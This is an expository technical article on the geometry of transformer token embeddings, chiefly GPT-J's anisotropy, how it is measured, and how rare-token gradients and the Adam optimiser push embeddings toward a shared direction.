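# Anisotropy in transformer embedding spaces, and why optimised inputs can lie apart from real tokens

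## What is an embedding space, and where in it do the real tokens lie?

A token embedding is the list of numbers that a language model stores for one token, a word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. This list is a vector, and all possible vectors of that length make up the model's embedding space. The vocabulary's embeddings occupy very little of this space. In some models, most of them also lie off to one side, with a direction in common, and researchers call this kind of uneven spread anisotropy. This layout matters to anyone using gradient descent to find an input that makes a model produce a chosen output, because the search moves freely through the space and can stop at a vector that belongs to no token.

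### From a word to the first layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass vectors through a stack of identically structured layers. Before the first layer runs, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks or runs of spaces. The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 50,257 tokens, each with its own number. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) gives an example in which "Hello world" becomes 15496 and 995. With a space in front, the first number changes to 18435, as Hugging Face documents in *Source code for transformers.tokenization_gpt2*. This tokenizer treats a leading space as part of the token, so "Hello" and " Hello" are separate vocabulary entries with separate vectors.

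The embedding matrix $E$ has $N$ rows, one for each token, and $d$ columns, one for each coordinate. Row $i$, written $x_i$, is the embedding of token $i$. To embed "Hello world", the model looks up rows 15496 and 995. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, writes this lookup as a multiplication, $x_i = E^\top e_i$, where $e_i$ is a column of $N$ entries that are all 0 except for a 1 in place $i$. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) describes input embeddings as context free because a token's row is the same whatever the neighbouring words are.

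GPT-J is a convenient example because few embedding spaces have had so much public scrutiny, though far stronger models have long since replaced it. The research group EleutherAI published its weights in 2021. The model card, *GPT-J 6B*, lists 28 layers, $d = 4{,}096$ and an embedding matrix of 50,400 rows. The tokenizer, which is the same as GPT-2's, uses only 50,257 of those rows. The other 143 belong to no token, so an average over the vocabulary has to exclude them. The matrix holds about 206 million numbers, a little over 3% of the model's parameters.

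Training starts from random rows and adjusts them step by step, and the resulting embeddings have considerable structure. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* reports that, in one language model's embeddings, one direction tracks the number of characters in a token and another marks whether the token begins with a space. The average difference between a country and its capital explained 18.58% of the variance for countries left out of the average, against 0.25% for a random vector. *Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes earlier work on GPT-J that found 26 directions, one per letter, which can be used to identify a token's first letter with 98% success.

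The row then enters the first layer. Before this step, GPT-2 adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. GPT-J handles position inside its attention mechanism (the part of each layer that moves information between tokens), so its first layer receives the row unchanged. After the first layer, the vector at each position is a hidden state, which depends on context.

After the last layer, the model uses a second table, the unembedding matrix $U$. Like $E$, it has one row $u_i$ per token, and the model computes a score for token $i$ as the inner product $h \cdot u_i$ with the final hidden state $h$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Some models use the same parameters for $E$ and $U$, which is called tied embeddings. GPT-J does not, according to the configuration that Hugging Face publishes for it. Guha compared each token's input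 row with its output row in several untied models and found the two largely at right angles. The place where a token enters such a model has little to do with the direction that raises its score at the end, so "near the real tokens" has to mean near the rows of $E$.

### Length, distance, angle and centre

The norm of a vector $x$ is its length, or equally its distance from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero:

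$$\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2}$$

The Euclidean distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference, $\|x - y\|$. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The centroid is the mean of all token embeddings:

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

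The nearest token by distance may not be the nearest by angle, and the two measures affect the network differently. Every layer of GPT-J begins with layer normalisation, which rescales the incoming vector to a standard length. Joseph Miller, commenting on the post by mwatkins, argued that any description of the geometry must allow for this step. Length still matters, because each layer adds its output to the unscaled vector, and a given addition turns a long vector less than a short one.

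### The tokens of GPT-J

mwatkins computed these quantities for all 50,257 tokens. The norms average about 2 and all lie between 1.74 and 2.24. The centroid sits 1.718 from the origin, nearly as far out as the tokens themselves. From the centroid to a token the mean distance is 1.003, and the great majority of tokens fall between 0.9 and 1.1. About 500 lie further away than that, up to 1.3, and about 1,000 lie closer, one of them at only 0.06.

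The post originally proposed that the tokens occupy two fuzzy hyperspherical shells at once, one of radius 2 around the origin and one of radius 1 around the centroid. It used a three-dimensional mock-up to show that the shells intersect in a peculiar ring-shaped region. Several commenters objected that the shells are unremarkable, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a random cloud of points forms a shell around any chosen point.

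Let $z$ be a random vector whose $d$ coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. Its squared length is a sum of $d$ squares, so it averages $d s^2$. Because the terms are independent, their chance deviations partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is only $s^2\sqrt{2d}$. The length itself therefore varies by about $1/\sqrt{2d}$ of its average, or 1.1% for 4,096 dimensions.

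Random vectors are also nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. An appendix to *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a derivation. If the axes are rotated so that the fixed direction lies along the first one, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each is $1/d$ on average, and the typical cosine has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 4{,}096$ that is 1/64, which corresponds to an angle within about one degree of 90.

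Now centre the cloud on $c$, so that a token is $x = c + z$, and measure its distance from any point $a$:

$$\|x - a\|^2 = \|c - a\|^2 + 2\,(c - a)\cdot z + \|z\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every token, and the last is almost the same because the length of $z$ varies little. The middle term is small because $z$ is nearly perpendicular to $c - a$. Every token therefore lies at about the same distance from $a$, wherever $a$ is. The commenter leogao demonstrated this in code with 10,000 Gaussian points in 1,000 dimensions, each coordinate shifted by 3. The points form a shell of radius 100 around the origin and a much smaller one around their own mean (the formula gives a radius of 31.6). Carl Feynman added in the same thread that such a cloud lies in infinitely many shells.

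With $a$ at the origin, the formula gives GPT-J's outer radius from its inner one as $\sqrt{1.718^2 + 1.003^2} = 1.99$, so the shell of radius 2 follows from the other two numbers. Two random tokens should lie about $\sqrt{2}$ times 1.003 apart, or 1.42, with little variation. mwatkins had sampled 10 million pairs, found that their distances fell in a narrow band, and suspected some kind of repulsion between tokens, but no repulsion is needed to explain the band. mwatkins accepted the correction and added a note to the post.

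The shell interpretation still appears in recent work, such as *Lost in Interpolation* (Nigam, Bansal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied a small diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several passes and uses GPT-2's vocabulary. It found that embedding norms were nearly constant from the most common tokens to the rarest, and took this as a sign of hyperspherical geometry. But a plain high-dimensional Gaussian cloud also has a nearly constant radius. The paper's experiments separately support paying attention to direction, since blending vectors along an arc produced better text than blending them along a straight line.

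The objection does not apply to two features of GPT-J's vocabulary. One is the centroid's distance from the origin. Dmitry Vaintrob, who explained the shells in the same comment thread, singled this out as unexpected, because random vectors mostly cancel when averaged. The centroid of 50,257 independent vectors of length 2, pointing in random directions, should lie about 0.009 from the origin. The measured distance is 1.718, about 190 times as large, so the tokens share a large common component, and the average cosine similarity between two of them is roughly 0.75.

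The tokens' distances from the centre vary too much for the cloud to be one round Gaussian. In leogao's view a single Gaussian would produce exactly the radii that mwatkins observed, and this is right for the average radii. But in a round Gaussian cloud of radius 1 in 4,096 dimensions, distances from the centre would have a standard deviation of 0.011. About 1,500 tokens, 3% of the vocabulary, differ from the mean distance by more than 0.1, or nine standard deviations. Some tokens do not belong to the bulk, including many glitch tokens, which the training text hardly contained, and the bulk itself may be wider in some directions than in others.

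GPT-J is typical of some models but not others. Its centroid's distance from the origin is about 86% of a typical token's length. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the input embeddings of eight recent models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its averages imply a figure of only 13 to 17% when every token is scaled to the same length. Guha studied dozens of open models and found one group whose tokens are nearly perpendicular to one another and another, mostly of smaller models, whose tokens are not. Nearly all the models in the second group tie their input and output embeddings. Tying cannot be the whole cause of a distant centroid, though, because GPT-J has one without tying and Guha found exceptions in both directions.

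Hidden states can be off-centre as well. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports the same two measurements for averaged hidden states at each layer. In GPT-2, the centroid's norm grows from 35 to 379, while the ratio of the mean distance from the centroid to that norm falls from around 0.8 to 0.3. In Google's Gemma-2, the ratio starts above 1 and settles at 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.58 for GPT-J's token embeddings.

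### Principal component analysis

Norms and distances reduce each vector to a single number, so they don't show in which directions a cloud of vectors is wide. Researchers mostly use principal component analysis (PCA) to find this out. It finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and plots the vectors along them. Northeastern University's *Week 4*, a course page on the geometry of representations, gives the following steps for an embedding matrix.

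1. Subtract the centroid from every row, $\tilde{x}_i = x_i - c$, and collect the results in a matrix $\tilde{E}$.
2. Take the singular value decomposition $\tilde{E} = P\,\Sigma\,Q^\top$. The columns $q_1, q_2, \dots$ of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, in order of how much the tokens vary along them. The numbers $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ measure that variation, and direction $k$ holds the share $\sigma_k^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ of the total variance.
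3. Project each row onto the first few directions. Its place on a two-dimensional plot is $(\tilde{x}_i \cdot q_1,\ \tilde{x}_i \cdot q_2)$.

Step 1 matters a great deal for a model like GPT-J, because the centroid accounts for about three quarters of the tokens' average squared length ($1.718^2$ out of 3.96). Without the subtraction, the first direction would be close to the centroid's, and one of the plot's two axes would mostly show that the tokens lie away from the origin.

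One can compare any other vector $z$ with the vocabulary by adding it to the same plot at $((z - c) \cdot q_1,\ (z - c) \cdot q_2)$. The plot leaves out the other 4,094 directions. If the variance were spread evenly over all 4,096, the two plotted directions would hold 0.05% of it, and points that coincide on the plot could be as far apart as any two tokens.

### Vectors that are not tokens

A transformer can process vectors that are not rows of $E$. Its first layer rescales a vector and multiplies it by matrices, which works for any 4,096 numbers. Hugging Face's code for GPT-J accepts vectors directly in place of token numbers. People who experimented with vectors that are not token embeddings called them "nokens", for non-tokens.

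An optimised input is a vector of this sort that someone finds by gradient descent. One chooses an output $y$, say a particular next word, keeps the model's weights fixed, and starts from some vector $z$. The loss is $L(z) = -\log p(y \mid z)$, which is small when the model gives $y$ a high probability. The gradient $\nabla_z L$ shows how the loss changes with each coordinate of $z$, and the search takes many small steps against it:

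$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z L(z)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. The same procedure can optimise several vectors at once, which are usually called a soft prompt when they serve as a prompt. A soft prompt of ten vectors in GPT-J has 40,960 adjustable numbers, whereas a prompt of ten real tokens allows only ten choices from the vocabulary, with no gradient to follow between one token and the next.

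GPT-J was trained on 402 billion tokens, and for each one the first layer received a row of the embedding matrix. The configuration turns off dropout on the embeddings (random deletion of coordinates during training), so the layer received no noisy copies of these rows. The rows changed gradually during training, so the layer also received earlier versions of each token's vector. Training did not directly cover any other vectors, and the model's output for them is whatever the learned weights happen to give.

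The part of the space that training never visited begins very close to the real tokens. Two ordinary GPT-J tokens each lie about 1.0 from the centroid, in nearly perpendicular directions. The point halfway between them is 0.71 from the centroid and 0.71 from either token, in a region that holds almost no tokens. Even a random point exactly 1.0 from the centroid is about 1.4 from nearly every token. The loss has a value and a slope at all these points, and nothing in gradient descent favours the embeddings used in training, so a search that isn't constrained to real tokens can end away from them.

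## How strongly do token embeddings share a direction, and how is that measured?

The embeddings of two random tokens from GPT-J's vocabulary have an average cosine similarity of about 0.75. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) reports the same average for six newer models, and it is 0.13 or less in five of them. The strength of the shared direction therefore varies widely between models. Researchers use several measures of it, and these can rank the same models in different orders. Many of the best-known results are about hidden states and may not hold for token embeddings.

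### The centroid and the remainder

Write each token embedding as the centroid plus whatever is left over:

$$x_i = c + r_i$$

Because $c$ is the mean of all the embeddings, the remainders $r_i$ add up to zero. The inner product of two tokens has four terms:

$$x_i \cdot x_j = \|c\|^2 + c \cdot r_i + c \cdot r_j + r_i \cdot r_j$$

Averaging over all pairs removes the last three, since each contains a remainder that averages to zero. (This counts each token's pairing with itself. In a vocabulary of 50,257, leaving those out hardly changes the result.) The average inner product is therefore $\|c\|^2$, and the average cosine follows after division by the lengths. If the tokens all have about the same length, and $\rho$ is the typical length of a remainder, then

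$$\text{average cosine} \approx \frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + \rho^2}$$

For GPT-J, mwatkins measured a length of 1.718 for the centroid and 1.003 for a typical remainder. These lengths give a typical cosine similarity between two tokens of 2.952 / (2.952 + 1.006), or 0.746, which corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees. This figure is calculated rather than measured directly, but it should be close because GPT-J's tokens differ little in length.

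The relation is exact if every embedding is first scaled to length 1. The average cosine then equals the squared length of the mean scaled vector. For the eight recent models whose scaled centroids lie 13 to 17% of a token's length from the origin, the average cosine is only 0.02 to 0.03.

Subtracting the centroid from every token embedding brings the average cosine similarity down to about zero. The centred embeddings sum to zero, so their average inner product is exactly zero, and their average cosine is close to zero when they have similar lengths, as they do in GPT-J.

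Centring matters when interpreting a single cosine. Suppose two GPT-J remainders have a cosine of $s$ and are both perpendicular to $c$. The cosine of the original embeddings is then $0.746 + 0.254\,s$, so an unrelated pair with $s = 0$ scores 0.75 and a clearly related pair with $s = 0.5$ scores 0.87. The common component compresses the differences between tokens into a quarter of the scale, which is why Shravan subtracts the mean before every comparison. Euclidean distance doesn't need this correction, because subtracting one embedding from another cancels $c$.

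A random vector without the common component $c$ has a cosine near 0 with every GPT-J token, far below the cosine between two unrelated tokens. A low raw cosine between an optimised input and the vocabulary may therefore mean only that the input lacks $c$.

### A cone, a drift or a few coordinates

Researchers have described anisotropy in three ways, and they based two of these descriptions largely on hidden states.

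The best-known picture of anisotropy is a narrow cone of vectors. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) studied BERT and GPT-2, two early transformers, and ELMo, an older model built on a recurrent network. He ran sentences from a set of semantic-similarity tasks through each model, sampled 1,000 word occurrences at random and averaged the cosine similarities between their vectors at each layer. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors of all words occupy such a cone, which tends to become narrower in higher layers.

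He used the input layer as his baseline and found it less anisotropic than almost all the layers above it. He took this as a sign that high anisotropy comes with mixing in context, or is at least a by-product of it. GPT-J is a counterexample to any strong version of that claim, because its token embeddings already have an average cosine similarity of 0.75 before any context is mixed in.

GPT-J's token embeddings can also be described as a cone, since the angle between a typical token and the centroid is about 30 degrees. That is narrow for a space in which random vectors are nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. The tokens sit near the surface of the cone, with few in the middle, because subtracting the centroid from an embedding nearly always leaves a vector of length about 1.

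In 2021, Biś and colleagues described the pattern as a common drift, in which the vectors surround a centre in many directions and that centre has moved away from the origin. An average cosine can't distinguish a drift from a cone, because it is high in both cases. Subtracting the centroid from every vector helps to tell them apart. If drift is the only cause, the remaining cloud is about equally wide in all directions. If the cloud is still much wider in some directions than in others, there is a second kind of unevenness that centring doesn't remove.

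The third account attributes most of the effect to a few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used the fact that a cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{u_k v_k}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Averaging each coordinate's term in the cosine over many pairs of tokens shows how much that coordinate contributes. The researchers fed random English Wikipedia articles to BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose embeddings all have 768 coordinates, and sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from each layer. In XLNet, one coordinate supplied 99.0% of the average cosine of 0.887 in layer 10, and 99.6% of the average of 0.981 in layer 11. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates supplied 97% of the average cosine of 0.885.

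These coordinates have means far from zero. In XLNet's final layer, the largest contributor has a mean of 180, while the others have a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. The vectors still form a cone, but its axis lies almost along one coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel argued that anisotropy in these models is not a global property of the space.

A large constant coordinate would raise every cosine by a similar amount without changing how the pairs rank by similarity. To test whether the dominant coordinates also affect this ranking, Timkey and van Schijndel removed them and correlated the new cosines with the old. Removing one coordinate from XLNet's last layer left a squared correlation of 0.028, so almost none of the original pattern remained. For GPT-2's last layer, the squared correlation was 0.819 with one coordinate removed and 0.232 with three.

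The result was quite different at the input. Removing the leading coordinate from the static embedding layer left the squared correlation at 0.999 in GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, though it fell to 0.810 in RoBERTa. So the dominant-coordinate account is well supported for late hidden states but mostly fails for differences between token embeddings. It could still apply to the average embedding in a particular model. mwatkins's figures for GPT-J give only the length of the centroid, which would be the same whether the offset were concentrated in a few coordinates or spread over thousands.

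A coordinate can dominate cosine similarity without having much effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosine correlated strongly with token position and punctuation, and were not the ones that affected the predictions most. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) had found similar outliers in the hidden states of BERT and RoBERTa, where the same coordinates had the largest or smallest value in layer after layer, and had linked them to the models' positional embeddings.

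### Measuring the spread around the centroid

One common measure is the share of total variance along the first principal component, or the first few. If GPT-J's token embeddings varied equally in every direction, each component would account for 0.02% of the variance.

Two papers can both report "variance in the first component" and mean different things, depending on whether they subtract the mean first. Without that subtraction, the share of variance in the first component mostly duplicates the information in the average cosine, and for GPT-J it would be at least 75%. Ethayarajh's version, which he calls maximum explainable variance, applies the formula to the matrix of hidden states, and its definition doesn't include subtracting the mean. He then corrects the result by deducting the same share for randomly chosen words.

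*IsoScore* (2021) combines the variances of all the components in one number. The procedure rotates the data onto its principal components and lists the $n$ variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. It scales the list to length $\sqrt{n}$, measures the distance from a list of ones, and converts this distance into the fraction of dimensions in use. A final rescaling makes the score run from 0 to 1. With some algebra the steps reduce to

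$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{D - 1}{n - 1}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Here $D$ is an effective number of directions. If $m$ directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, $D$ equals $m$. The score is 1 when the variance is equal in every direction and 0 when the points lie on a line.

A single high-variance direction can greatly lower the score. If one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space holds 10% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, $D$ is about 98 and the score is 0.024. If that direction holds half the variance, $D$ is about 4 and the score falls below 0.001. The other 4,095 directions still carry half the variance, so a low IsoScore does not mean that they are empty.

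Shifting the whole cloud can move the average cosine from 0 almost to 1, but it leaves IsoScore unchanged because IsoScore uses only variances. When every coordinate of the Gaussian cloud in 1,000 dimensions is shifted by 3, the average cosine is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9, which looks extremely anisotropic, but the IsoScore is 1 because the true variances are equal. The opposite disagreement occurs for points along a line through the origin, half on each side. Their cosines are all 1 or −1 and average to zero, which looks isotropic, but the IsoScore is 0.

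A further measure uses what mathematicians call a partition function. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, applied it to hidden states. For a direction $u$ of length 1, it adds up an exponential over all $N$ vectors:

$$F(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{u \cdot x_i}$$

If the embeddings are isotropic, $F$ is about the same in every direction $u$. The score is the smallest value of $F$ divided by the largest, over the principal directions of the uncentred embeddings. A score of 1 means the embeddings are isotropic.

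The table applies these measures to an idealised cloud that has GPT-J's two radii and is perfectly round about its centroid. All the values are derived. GPT-J's actual cloud is not perfectly round, so its IsoScore would be lower.

| Measure | Idealised cloud | After centring | With every vector twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Length of the mean vector | 1.72 | 0 | 3.44 |
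| Variance in the first component, mean subtracted | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| IsoScore | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partition-function score | 0.18 | 1 | 0.03 |

Doubling every vector changes two of the five measures, the length of the mean vector and the partition-function score, even though all angles and proportions stay the same. These two measures are therefore poor guides for comparing models whose embeddings are on different scales.

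### Centring, removing components and looking locally

For older static word vectors, which assign each word one vector regardless of context, Mu and Viswanath proposed a two-step correction in 2018. One subtracts the mean and then removes the part of each vector that lies along the top $m$ principal components:

$$x_i' = r_i - \sum_{k=1}^{m} (r_i \cdot q_k)\, q_k$$

They found that the mean and the leading components mostly encoded word frequency, as Shravan recounts, and that vectors without them did better on downstream tasks. Subtracting the mean removes the offset that the vectors share, and dropping the leading components removes the directions in which they vary most around it.

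Timkey and van Schijndel used a simpler correction for hidden states, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation so that no coordinate could dominate through size alone. The cosines then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and the apparent decline in quality towards the last layers disappeared.

A single centre may be the wrong reference point if the vectors form several groups. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021), Cai, Huang and colleagues identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces among the hidden states of models such as BERT. They argued that contextual spaces are isotropic when each cluster is measured from its own centre. On this view, a high average cosine over the whole space is weak evidence of how freely the vectors spread within a cluster.

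Rajaee and Pilehvar tested the idea on the hidden states of three models. They grouped the vectors into clusters, subtracted each cluster's mean and computed the partition-function score. With 20 clusters, BERT's score rose from 0.00005 to 0.26 and RoBERTa's from 0.000003 to 0.60. This supports local isotropy in those two models, though both scores remain well below 1.

GPT-2's score, by contrast, started at about $10^{-174}$ and never got above about $10^{-41}$, whatever the number of clusters. Subtracting the overall mean alone made it worse. Rajaee and Pilehvar noted that this result contradicts Cai and colleagues, and attributed the disagreement to the earlier work's use of cosines. Their plot of GPT-2's hidden states after local centring shows the points stretched along a horizontal line. Random pairs drawn from such a shape have cosines that average to nearly zero, even though the shape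 is not round.

An average cosine near zero after local centring is weak evidence of local isotropy, because centring makes the average inner product zero in any cluster, whatever its shape. The partition-function score is also flawed, because it depends on the length of the vectors. GPT-2's score of $10^{-174}$ is about $e^{-400}$, and exponents of that size are possible only because its hidden states can be hundreds of units long. The plot and the score both indicate that GPT-2 is locally anisotropic, but the score exaggerates how much more anisotropic it is than BERT.

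Both kinds of correction helped on semantic tasks. Rajaee and Pilehvar measured how well sentence similarities computed from the hidden states matched human ratings on a standard benchmark. GPT-2's rank correlation with the ratings, multiplied by 100, was 24.8 with the raw vectors, 55.7 after removing the top components of the whole space, and 62.3 after removing them cluster by cluster. The corresponding scores for BERT were 47.4, 65.5 and 66.0, so working cluster by cluster added much less than it did for GPT-2.

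However, the removed directions carried information about sentence structure in clusters of punctuation marks and common words such as "the", and about tense in clusters of verbs. Before the removal, GPT-2's vectors for a verb were closer together when the tense matched and the meaning differed (a mean distance of 48.2) than when the meaning matched and the tense differed (50.9). After the removal, the two distances were almost equal. A correction that improves semantic similarity can therefore discard information that another task would need.

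### Six recent models

Shravan compares input embeddings, where tokens enter the model, across six open models from 2024 and 2025 with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. For each model, Shravan reports the length of the mean embedding and the average cosine between uncentred embeddings. The last column below applies the centroid formula to those two figures and assumes that a model's token embeddings all have about the same length.

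| Model | Length of the mean embedding | Average cosine | Implied length of a typical token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 98 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.25 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1.3 |

Shravan concludes that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has about 60 times more anisotropy than the next model, Llama (21.99 versus 0.35). This comparison excludes SmolLM2, which Shravan sets aside as the smallest and least-trained of the six models. With SmolLM2 included, the factor is 10.

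The larger problem is that the length of the mean vector depends on the scale of the embeddings. By average cosine, GPT-OSS-120B ranks fourth of the six models, behind SmolLM2, Llama and Gemma. This ranking is compatible with its long mean vector if its embeddings are very long, around 98 units against 1 to 3 in the other models. A minority of extremely long embeddings could produce a similar combination. GPT-J's mean vector is 13 times shorter than that of GPT-OSS-120B, but it accounts for about 75% of its tokens' average squared length, compared with roughly 5% in GPT-OSS-120B, so comparing models by the length of the mean vector can be misleading.

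Shravan acknowledges that the two measures pick out different things in GPT-OSS-120B and SmolLM2. But the explanation describes GPT-OSS-120B's low cosine as alignment that remains after centring, while the heading above the same number labels it as uncentred. If the heading is right, the comparison shows that GPT-OSS-120B has an unusual scale, but gives no reason to think its tokens share a direction unusually strongly.

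DeepSeek-V3-Base has the lowest average cosine of the six, at 0.01, but its token embeddings still share a weak common direction. That average puts their centroid at about a tenth of a typical token's length from the origin. If the model's 129,280 tokens pointed in independent random directions, the centroid would lie at about 0.3% of that length.

The remainders also have structure. Shravan looked up the nearest neighbours of 20 words in each model, using cosine similarity after centring. About half of the five nearest neighbours were the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation. For "run" in DeepSeek-V3-Base, all five were such variants rather than related words like "running" or "runner". An optimised input therefore has to move through a space where the tokens nearest a word are often variants of it.

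## What in training produces the shared direction, and is it a defect?

A language model's embeddings start as random vectors, whose centroid lies very close to the origin. Training moves the centroid a long way in GPT-J and much less in most recent models. Researchers have attributed the shared direction to the loss function, which pushes rare tokens in a common direction; the optimiser, which magnifies that push; and self-attention, which can give hidden states a separate common direction. The push on rare tokens starts at the output matrix, so it reaches the input embeddings directly only in models that use the same matrix for both.

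### The push on tokens that never occur

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer to translate between English and German and found that almost every pair of its word embeddings had a positive cosine similarity. Vectors from Word2Vec, an older method for learning word embeddings, were spread around the origin. The translation model used tied embeddings, meaning that the same vectors represented words at the input and scored them at the output, and Gao and colleagues looked for the cause in the output role.

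Suppose the final hidden state is $h$ and the correct next token is $t$. The loss is

$$L = -\log p_t = -h \cdot u_t + \log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h \cdot u_j}$$

and its gradient with respect to the output vector of token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - \delta_{it})\, h$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives token $i$, and $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent therefore moves the correct token's vector towards $h$ by $\eta(1 - p_t)h$ and every other vector away from $h$ by $\eta p_i h$.

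A token that never occurs in the training text is never the correct answer, so its output vector only ever moves away. Over $S$ predictions its total movement is

$$\Delta u_i = -\eta \sum_{s=1}^{S} p_i^{(s)}\, h^{(s)}$$

Softmax probabilities are always positive, so every prediction contributes to the total push on an unseen token's embedding. Contexts in which the model rates the token as likelier get more weight, but the total still points away from the average hidden state $\bar{h}$ as long as every hidden state lies within 90 degrees of $\bar{h}$. Ethayarajh's average cosine of nearly 1 for GPT-2's last layer suggests that real models can come close to meeting this condition. Unseen tokens receive similar pushes, so their embeddings move in similar directions.

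Under plain gradient descent, each push lowers the token's score. $p_i$ falls exponentially with the score, so the next push is weaker. If the hidden states were all alike, the score would keep falling indefinitely, but only as the logarithm of the number of steps.

Gao and colleagues proved more generally that if some direction $v$ has a negative inner product with every hidden state, then moving an unseen token's vector along $v$ always lowers the loss, and the optimum lies infinitely far away. Such a direction exists exactly when the origin is outside the convex hull of the hidden states (the set of all their weighted averages).

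They argued that layer normalisation nearly always guarantees this, and its arithmetic shows why. It first turns the hidden state into a vector $n$ whose coordinates sum to zero. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g_k$ and adds a learned shift $b_k$, giving $h_k = g_k n_k + b_k$. Dividing by the gains and adding up the coordinates gives

$$\sum_k \frac{h_k}{g_k} = \sum_k \frac{b_k}{g_k}$$

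The right-hand side is the same for every hidden state, so unless it is zero, either the vector with coordinates $1/g_k$ or its opposite has a negative inner product with every hidden state. Llama and many other recent models use a simpler normalisation that rescales without subtracting the mean or adding a shift, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Nearly all tokens in a real vocabulary occur in the training data, but many are very rare. In the translation data, more than 90% of words had a frequency below 1 in 10,000. Gao and colleagues showed that, under smoothness assumptions, the best position for a rare word is close to the best position for an unseen one, because almost none of the sentences that affect its vector contain it. Rare words therefore end up near each other regardless of their meaning.

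In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) froze the embeddings of rare tokens during training while updating the rest. This alone reduced degeneration across the whole vocabulary, including frequent tokens, which supports the view that rare tokens play a leading role.

### Why the optimiser matters

The push on rare tokens cannot move the centroid by itself. Adding the same vector $a$ to every output vector raises every score by $h \cdot a$, and softmax ignores a constant added to all the scores. The loss is therefore completely flat when the cloud moves as a whole, and the gradients have to cancel:

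$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - \delta_{it})\, h = (1 - 1)\, h = 0$$

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4, that token's vector moves by $0.6\,\eta h$ towards $h$, and the other tokens' vectors move away from it by a total of $0.6\,\eta h$. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, pointed out that these movements cancel, so plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, leaves the centroid of the output vectors where it started. Rare tokens can still drift away from $\bar{h}$, but frequent ones must then drift towards it.

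Language models are usually trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, known as the second moment, and divides the parameter's step by the square root of that average. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured these averages for token embeddings and found them roughly proportional to the token's frequency, with an average $R^2$ of 0.85. For the same gradient, a token that makes up one millionth of the text therefore takes steps about 100 times as large as a token that makes up one hundredth of it.

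A toy vocabulary of ten tokens shows the effect. At the start of training, the model gives each token a probability of 0.1, but one token is correct 91% of the time and each of the others 1%. If the hidden states are all close to $\bar{h}$, the average plain step moves the frequent token by 0.81 towards $\bar{h}$ and each of the nine rare tokens by 0.09 away, in units of $\eta\bar{h}$, so the steps sum to zero. Dividing each token's step by the square root of its frequency changes the frequent token's step to 0.85 towards $\bar{h}$ and each rare token's step to 0.9 away. The rare tokens' steps now total 8.1, which is more than the frequent token's 0.85, so the centroid moves away from $\bar{h}$.

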